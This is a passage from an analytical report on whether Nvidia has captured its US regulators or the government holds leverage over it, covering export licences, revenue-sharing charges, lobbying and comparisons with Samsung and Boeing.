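When the Korean government pardoned Samsung's leader in 2022, Samsung Electronics made up about a fifth of the Korean stock market's value and about a fifth of the country's exports. Its revenue in 2021 equalled about 13 per cent of Korean GDP, although that includes goods it made abroad. Even at its share price peak in October 2026, Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 was less than half of Samsung's in the Korean market. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, annualised, equals only about 1.4 per cent of American GDP.

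Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson, was running Samsung as vice-chairman when prosecutors arrested him in February 2017 for bribing a friend of President Park Geun-hye. He wanted the government's support for a merger that would strengthen his family's control of the group. A court sentenced him to five years in prison that August, but an appeal court halved and suspended the sentence in February 2018. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, and in January 2021 he went back to prison with a two-and-a-half-year sentence for bribes worth about $8 million.

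President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against pardoning people convicted of such crimes. His government paroled Lee in August 2021, after Lee had spent a total of 18 months in prison. The justice minister said the ministry had considered the national economy and the effects of the pandemic. Moon's office said many people hoped Lee would help the country with semiconductors and vaccines. A five-year ban on working for Samsung still applied, but Lee travelled to the United States that November on company business, and officials argued that unpaid work didn't break the ban.

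Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, pardoned Lee in August 2022 and ended the ban. The justice minister, Han Dong-hoon, said the pardon would help Korea overcome an economic crisis. Lee became Samsung's chairman two months later. His father, Lee Kun-hee, who led Samsung before him, received presidential pardons in 1997 and 2009.

Samsung's results don't support the government's argument well. Its shares rose by about a quarter during Lee's first year in prison, and it made record profits in 2017. Demand for memory chips was booming, so the company could have done even better with Lee in charge. In 2023, with Lee free and pardoned, its chip division lost about 15 trillion won in a memory slump, and the company fell behind SK Hynix in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Supporters argued that only Lee could approve very large investments. Samsung did announce a plan worth 240 trillion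 won less than two weeks after his parole, though it would probably have had to invest heavily anyway.

The state was firmer where the law left officials little choice. When Lee Kun-hee died in 2020, his family owed more than 12 trillion won in inheritance tax, over half the value of the estate. The family arranged to pay in instalments over five years, and some members sold Samsung shares to raise the money. The tax was easier to enforce than a rule that cut Samsung's production, because it fell on the owners and cost the company nothing directly. Ministers also had no power to waive it for the sake of the economy.

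### What differs for Nvidia

Nvidia sells mostly to private companies, so debarment would hardly hurt it. Punishing Nvidia would also hurt the government less than punishing a defence contractor does. When the Air Force suspended Boeing, it granted waivers because it risked having no rocket for its satellites. If BIS froze Nvidia's sales to Malaysia, no American agency would go without chips. The defence cases therefore make restricting Nvidia's exports look harder than it is. They are a better guide to a ban on sales inside the United States, which would hurt cloud companies that also serve the military.

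American officials can't post inspectors at TSMC's factories in Taiwan as they do at Lockheed Martin's plants, and they would need Taiwan's help to see production records. Having factories abroad also changes the politics. Lockheed Martin employs about 123,000 people, 93 per cent of them in the United States, so many members of Congress represent its workers. Nvidia has far fewer employees, and pressure to protect it comes more from shareholders.

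Samsung has many of its chip factories in South Korea, and one family has controlled the company for three generations. Korean officials were protecting jobs, exports and that family's leadership. The White House had a narrower concern when it pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, since no factory would have closed without him. But investors reacted far more strongly to Huang's resignation than they had to Lee's imprisonment.

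### Rules, fines and personal liability

Rules have the best record in these cases. The FAA kept Boeing's 737 MAX grounded and Korea collected inheritance tax from Samsung's controlling family, although both companies were important to their economies. The closest equivalents for Nvidia are a ban on a class of chip and a location check for every exporter. Officials would find it harder to relax such a rule quietly than to delay one company's punishment. But the grounding followed two crashes, which supports the view that a cap on chips would need an accident first.

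Boeing and RTX paid penalties that were small compared with their revenue, and none of the criminal settlements took away a company's right to sell. A fine would probably not stop Nvidia from doing business either, so prosecutors should accept a smaller one if that gets them an independent monitor. Boeing's 2025 agreement instead required a large payment and no monitor.

Personal liability usually falls on people below the top. Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, a test pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid a $1 million civil penalty for misleading investors. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for later safety failures, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. But in an earlier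 scandal, Boeing's finance chief, Michael Sears, served four months in prison after offering a job to an Air Force official who was overseeing Boeing contracts.

Lee's case shows that a court can imprison the head of a systemically important company without ruining it, but also that a government may cut the sentence short. American presidents can pardon federal crimes too, and Trump went to great lengths to get Huang back even though Huang faced no charge. If prosecutors found a crime at Nvidia, they would probably charge managers who approved particular sales and settle with the company. Boeing's experience supports preparing a successor to Huang. It lost two chief executives in 15 months, Phil Condit in December 2003 during the contracting scandals and Harry Stonecipher in March 2005 over a relationship with a colleague, but kept delivering aircraft.

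## Regulatory capture against state leverage

The American government has strong leverage over Nvidia, which needs permission to sell its best chips in much of the world, so the argument that the company has captured its regulators is incomplete. But officials are not obliged to use that leverage for security. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also used it to raise money, bargain with China and lift Nvidia's share price.

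### What counts as capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry, by its own efforts, repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest toward its own. The theory's best-known form comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 and gives one company $300 million. The company would willingly spend $10 million to keep the rule, while hardly anyone else would spend an afternoon opposing it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to set looser limits where farmers owned many lorries, and stricter ones where railways carried freight over distances short enough for lorries to compete.

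Stigler was mostly explaining why industries want regulation, often to keep out competitors. Nvidia mostly wants less of it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss allowed for this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited, by including cases where an industry weakens rules that already exist. They also thought people used the word for any decision they disliked, and asked for three things before anyone used it:

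- a statement of the public interest that others could dispute;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to explain a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss called capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the rules still did some good. Chip controls could be at most weakly captured, since China has far less computing power than it could buy without them.

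In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described the reverse of capture, which economists call *rent extraction*. Politicians threaten a company with a harmful rule and then take payment for dropping it. A donation followed by a favourable decision fits both theories, so distinguishing them requires knowing the company's position before the bargaining started. The company gains something new under capture, while under rent extraction it pays to get back what it already had.

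### Lobbying, gifts and shares

Nvidia's in-house lobbying team reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, seven times the 2024 figure (Pritchard, 2026, *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*). Nvidia makes that much gross profit in under eight minutes. The total was still less than Meta's $26.29 million, Amazon's $17.89 million and Microsoft's $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

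CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) gives a larger figure, nearly $10.5 million, for the campaign to protect sales to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of the total in the public filings. Much of that may be the association's money, and a trade group's filings don't show what each member wanted.

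OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). But the companies don't all want the same thing, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter chip controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and Nvidia $1.25 million.

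Nvidia has still beaten richer opponents in Congress. Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip designers serve American customers before selling to China, but Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". A year later, when Nvidia's dealings with China were front-page news, congressional leaders agreed to put stricter chip measures into the next defence bill despite the company's continued lobbying. The two bills fit well with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually win on technical questions that voters ignore, and lose much of that advantage once voters start to care.

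Nvidia's lobbyists include one who spent eight years working in Congress and another who represented Intel on export controls, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Such backgrounds are common in Washington. Nvidia has also set up a political action committee, through which employees can support candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Such a committee can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

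Jensen Huang's access to President Trump probably matters more than all of this. Huang advises the White House on AI and has negotiated with Trump in person over what Nvidia may sell. In early December 2025, days before Trump allowed H200 sales to China, Huang also met Republican senators behind closed doors, and most of them would not discuss the conversation afterwards (Fortune, 2025). Trump's advisers have ties to the industry too. Mascaro and Jalonick write that Lutnick has close ties with Nvidia. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI in 2025, argued for selling more American chips abroad and had an ethics waiver that let him work on AI policy while keeping some technology investments.

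Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom, about five times its yearly lobbying budget. It asked to remain anonymous, though Huang acknowledged the gift in October 2025 without giving the amount, according to Occhino. Two months later Trump allowed the H200 sales. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has linked the gift to Trump's handling of the intelligence allegations about Huang. The timing is consistent with a link to either the sales or the allegations but doesn't prove one. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also gave to the ballroom, so a large technology company that gave nothing would have stood out.

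Trump also owns Nvidia shares. Madhani and Rugaber reported that his holdings grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The share price rose by about two-fifths that year, so most of the increase must have come from purchases. The White House replied that outside institutions manage the portfolio with computer models that copy recognised indexes, and that neither Trump nor any relative can influence the trades. The size of the holdings is consistent with that, since Nvidia made up about 7.5 per cent of the S&P 500 at the time and index portfolios worth between $170 million and $770 million would hold similar amounts.

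The reply deals with who chooses the shares, but Trump still has an interest in their price because he knows from his own disclosures that he owns them. If the accounts held the same number of shares on 23 November 2026, when Huang returned, they gained about $2.6 million to $12 million that day. The federal law that bars officials from decisions affecting their own investments doesn't apply to the president.

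### Three decisions and the missing proof

Three decisions look most like capture. The table shows how far each meets the test.

| Decision | Sign of a move away from the public interest | What Nvidia did | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the H20 ban, July 2025 | BIS had warned in April that the chips might go into Chinese supercomputers | Lobbied, and Huang met Trump | That Trump would have kept the ban without Nvidia's pressure, given China's hold on rare earths |
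| H200 licences, from January 2026 | Approved buyers include firms that the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies | Huang negotiated terms with Trump | What officials advised, and how much the promised revenue mattered |
| Delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, 2025–26 | Several departments wanted the listing for months | Its general counsel contacted investigators | That anyone delayed the listing for Nvidia's sake |

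The H20 reversal fits rent extraction better than capture. Until April 2025 Nvidia sold the chip to China without a licence or a payment to the government. After August it needed a licence, and the government expected 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia was better off than in May but worse off than in March. The public interest is also in dispute, because Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That argument may be wrong, but Carpenter and Moss wanted critics to answer claims of this kind before alleging capture.

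The H200 decision is the best candidate for regulatory capture. It let Nvidia sell China a kind of chip that China could not legally buy before. Huang lobbied for it openly, and Occhino cites a Financial Times report that his efforts frustrated national security officials. The buyers also weaken the government's case. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Commerce approved nearly 580,000 chips, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee named Alibaba and Tencent among the designated military companies on the list of buyers. But Trump also wanted a share of the revenue and good relations with Beijing, and might have approved the sales for those reasons alone. Notes of the advice he received would help to show why he approved them.

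The simplest explanation for the delay in the Megaspeed case remains the general halt in blacklisting during the trade truce with China. But in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), unnamed insiders describe several smuggling cases that "died inside Commerce" and say that investigators turned to the FBI. If documents confirm this, the evidence for capture would be much stronger, because Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern rather than a single delay. Someone would still have to show that Nvidia had asked for the cases to be stopped, because Lutnick could have had his own reasons, such as protecting the truce.

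BIS has tightened the controls more often than it has loosened them, so as a whole they don't fit the pattern of regulatory capture.

Nvidia is not the only company accused of capture. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) called the Biden administration's diffusion rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". The rule capped most countries in the middle group at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each until 2027, but chips for approved American cloud companies didn't count towards the cap. A foreign competitor could use up its country's allowance with one large cluster. This resembles Stigler's theory, in which established companies benefit from rules that shut out new ones. But benefiting from a rule is not enough to meet the test for capture. Microsoft publicly asked the Trump administration to loosen the rule in February 2025, which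 would be surprising if it had designed the rule.

### What the government can hold over Nvidia

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why companies like Nvidia give governments power. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) and cut others off from it (the *chokepoint effect*). The paper's best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to order payments. After 2001 the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

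Nvidia is this kind of hub. Its customer lists and location software show where computing power is going, and states can use export licences to control who may have it. Farrell and Newman mainly studied how states use hubs against other states, but they accepted that a state first needs the laws and institutions to command the hub. The question with Nvidia is whether its economic weight interferes with the state's ability to command it.

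Licences are the government's strongest instrument, and since November they have covered Malaysia, Singapore and other countries where Nvidia expects sales. A broad tariff on chips is a weaker threat because nearly all of Nvidia's best chips come from Taiwan, so it would raise costs for American data centres and slow the investment boom that Trump wants. Trump's 25 per cent tariff of January 2026 therefore exempted chips for use in American data centres.

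Antitrust law gives the government the most leverage when Nvidia needs approval for something. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it buying Arm, the British chip designer, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. A case against its existing business would be much slower. It would also be a poor tool for export policy, since a court would have to decide whether Nvidia had harmed competition, which has little to do with where its chips end up.

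The government's newest source of leverage over companies is owning shares in them. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, changed course after a meeting, and weeks later announced that the government would take a 10 per cent stake. The government paid $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. By late November 2026 the administration had announced 49 investments worth $30.8 billion, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and it holds veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel.

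Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia, telling the New York Post in early December, "Maybe I should do it." Cameron cites a Semafor report that officials regarded the idea as serious, though Trump had not yet raised it with the company. Nvidia has no large unpaid grants to convert, so the government would have to buy shares at the market price or demand them in return for licences.

A stake would give the government votes, and possibly information, but it would also make strict rules more expensive for the government. Ten per cent of Nvidia was worth about $340 billion in early December. Nvidia's shares fell about 5 percentage points more than the market after past export controls, and a fall of that size would take $17 billion off the stake, more than seventy times the annual budget of BIS. The government already gains from Nvidia's profits through taxes, but tax receipts change slowly,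 while the value of a stake would be in the news every day.

### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers

Nvidia's suppliers are also hubs, and most of them are outside the United States. American law reaches some of them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers goods made abroad with American tools or software. In 2020 the US used it to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei. In December 2024 it used the rule again to stop Samsung, SK Hynix and America's Micron from selling the most useful high-bandwidth memory to China. ASML needs Dutch export licences, so Washington worked through the Dutch government, which has withheld a licence for the most advanced machines since 2019 and restricted some older ones since 2023.

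These controls hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China, so they cost Nvidia nothing directly and may even help it. A government worried about Nvidia's share price therefore has no reason to relax them to protect Nvidia.

TSMC would be the natural place to enforce a worldwide limit on AI chips, because buyers could not escape it by switching to another American designer. But TSMC accounts for around two-fifths of Taiwan's main share index, several times Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500. ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands, and South Korea has already released Samsung's chairman from prison early because of the company's importance to the country. Moving the control up the supply chain would avoid regulating Nvidia directly, but would leave the decision to governments that depend even more on a single company.

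### The 15 and 25 per cent charges

In August 2025 the administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. For the H200, Trump asked for 50 per cent. "I thought 50 percent was too high, and I suggested 15 percent," Huang told House members on 1 December 2026, according to the transcript that Cameron quotes. Trump settled on 25 per cent. Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift for us".

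Huang also said it would be very hard to make a profit at 50 per cent. Nvidia's accounts don't quite support that. At its average margin, and if the charge applied to the full price, it would keep these amounts from a $100 sale, before its other costs:

- no charge: $74.80
- 15 per cent: $59.80
- 25 per cent: $49.80
- 50 per cent: $24.80

The last figure is low for Nvidia but high for most manufacturers. The true margin on these sales may be lower because the H200 must go through extra testing.

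Both charges have legal problems. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports, though it allows real user fees. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and so didn't match the port services that exporters used. Huang described the 25 per cent as a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). But inspecting a $30,000 chip costs no more than inspecting a $10,000 one, so a percentage of the price has the same flaw as the harbour charge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids fees for considering a licence application.

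The 15 per cent charge never reached a court. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned investors that any request for the money "may subject us to litigation" (Fortune, 2025).

For the H200, the administration used an import tariff. Chips made in Taiwan come to the United States for testing, the government charges 25 per cent when they arrive, and they then go on to China. The legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports to protect national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge licence fees on imported oil under the same section. According to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), Teter warned that paying the government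 directly had no legal basis, and the administration then devised the tariff. This account comes from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, describing a private interview, so the transcript may add qualifications.

A critic could still call the tariff an export tax, since the chips are imported only to be exported again. The government normally refunds duty on re-exported goods, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund. But somebody would have to sue, and a charge of doubtful legality can last for years because Nvidia wants the licences, AMD is under the same arrangement, and Chinese buyers are unlikely to turn to an American court.

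The money so far has been small:

| Charge | Sales it could apply to | Most it could have raised |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on the H20 | About $50 million, August to October 2025 | $7.5 million |
| 25% on the H200 | Under 1% of one quarter's data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million | $220 million |

The H20 sales figure comes from Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filing, and the H200 figure comes from *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). The Treasury may not have received even the $7.5 million, since no regulation ever required the 15 per cent. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

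The potential revenue is much larger. At an illustrative price of $30,000, the 580,000 licensed chips would sell for $17.4 billion and raise about $4.4 billion. Huang, who has reason to choose a high number, put the Chinese market that Nvidia has given up at about $100 billion a year, a quarter of which would be $25 billion. Even $25 billion is less than half a per cent of federal spending, so the money alone shouldn't tempt a president to sell chips that officials think dangerous. Announcing it might be useful politically.

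The charge gives the government leverage over Nvidia because the president can raise it, lower it or withdraw the licence. It also gives the government a financial interest in sales to China. The government collects up to $15.70 in corporate tax (21 per cent of $74.80) from a $100 sale to an American customer. It collects $25 from the tariff and up to $10.50 in tax, or about $35, from the same sale to China. The controls are meant to keep the chip out of China, but the Treasury earns more than twice as much when it is sold there.

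While chips are scarce, Nvidia has the opposite incentive, because it keeps $25 more by selling at home. In a slump, the extra chips would have no American buyer, so the company and the Treasury would both gain from selling them to China. Officials would then have a financial interest in the security policy they set. That conflict of interest seems a worse problem than the sums raised so far, and a fixed fee that only covered the cost of inspection would avoid it.

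### What Beijing can do to Nvidia

China has shown that it can make American export licences ineffective. Chinese officials first blocked imports of the H200, then let in small quantities, with larger volumes going through Hong Kong, according to BigGo Finance. Nvidia wrote off $400 million of H200 stock, and by late 2026 it had stopped selling the chip to China under licence. Washington had in effect closed the Chinese market to stronger chips, and Beijing had closed it to the ones Washington allowed.

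Beijing could also use an antitrust case against Nvidia. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, in 2020, China approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later made that condition impossible to meet in full. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law. The White House said in November that Beijing would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the trade truce. Because the case has followed the trade talks, it looks like a bargaining tool, and Beijing could reopen it.

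These threats matter less than they did, because China now accounts for only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Beijing has more power over the company when it puts pressure on Washington. Its limits on rare earth exports helped bring about the H20 reversal. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences for some foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The measure imitated the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it the next month, but had shown that it too could use its central place in a supply chain to cut off other countries.

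Nvidia benefited when Beijing pressured Washington to loosen the controls, and lost when Beijing refused the chips. A policy shaped by trade talks can therefore look like regulatory capture even when the company had little influence on it.

### Who holds the levers, and what they use them for

Several parts of the American government can act on Nvidia, and they have wanted different things.

| Instrument | Who decides | Recent use | Apparent purpose |
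|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for China | Commerce, on the president's instructions | Nearly 580,000 H200s approved | Revenue and trade talks |
| Tariff | President | 25% on H200s bound for China | Revenue |
| Remote-access rule | Treasury and National Security Council, through Commerce | Tightened in November 2026 | National security |
| Blacklisting | Committee chaired by Commerce | Megaspeed, after 17 months | National security, delayed during the truce |
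| Pressure on the board | President and vice president | Huang's reinstatement | Share prices and rivalry with China |
| Legislation | Congress | Chip measures for the defence bill | National security |

None of these uses was meant to make AI systems safer. Keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces is a security aim, though it may also slow the development of dangerous AI in China. Washington has not asked Nvidia to help check what American developers are training. It could make such help a condition of export licences, as it could with location checks, but the evidence of its leverage so far comes from export policy.

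The president has the most power and has used it for the widest range of purposes. Trump negotiated the charge personally and telephoned Huang twice in the eleven days Huang was out of office. Mollman and Feldman report that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. More seriously, Osmonbekov reports that Trump said he had assured the directors that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities law if they rehired Huang.

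If Trump meant this, he agreed to give up enforcement to get Huang reinstated. That would be the clearest case so far of a president doing so for the sake of a share price. Neither theory fully explains it, because the president wanted Huang back at least as much as the company did, and the board had refused before it agreed. The promise may also have little legal force. The SEC was still examining the accounts after Trump spoke, and BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Huang returned. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring export cases, so the next administration, which takes office in January 2029, could still charge offences committed from early 2024. Only a pardon would bind that administration, and a pardon doesn't cover civil penalties from regulators.

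Commerce both promotes and restricts American exports, and these two jobs conflict. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reluctant to blacklist Chinese companies, but its under secretary told staff to follow the rules strictly, so the department was probably divided. Sworn testimony from Lutnick about who asked for the Megaspeed delay would be better evidence than anything available now.

The Treasury has been tougher than one might expect from the department responsible for financial markets. It wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist and helped to write the November rule. But its secretary, Scott Bessent, also treated the 15 per cent charge as a model for other companies and helped to get Huang back. Bessent may see no contradiction, because the November rule cost Nvidia little while demand was strong, whereas Huang's absence was costing shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars. It is not yet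 clear whether he would be as strict if a rule cost Nvidia much more.

On the evidence so far, the government has more power over Nvidia than Nvidia has over it. The company accepted a charge that its own lawyer thought had no legal basis, dropped a large customer soon after officials asked for records, and began to require location tracking as Congress prepared to demand it. Nvidia succeeded mainly when one person could make the decision and also wanted something from the company. Such bargains are harder to strike when they need the agreement of several departments or a vote in Congress.

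Congress could limit such deals by law. Huang told House members that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 per cent on Blackwell chips. The OVERWATCH Act would rule out that deal while its ban lasted, however much Nvidia offered to pay.
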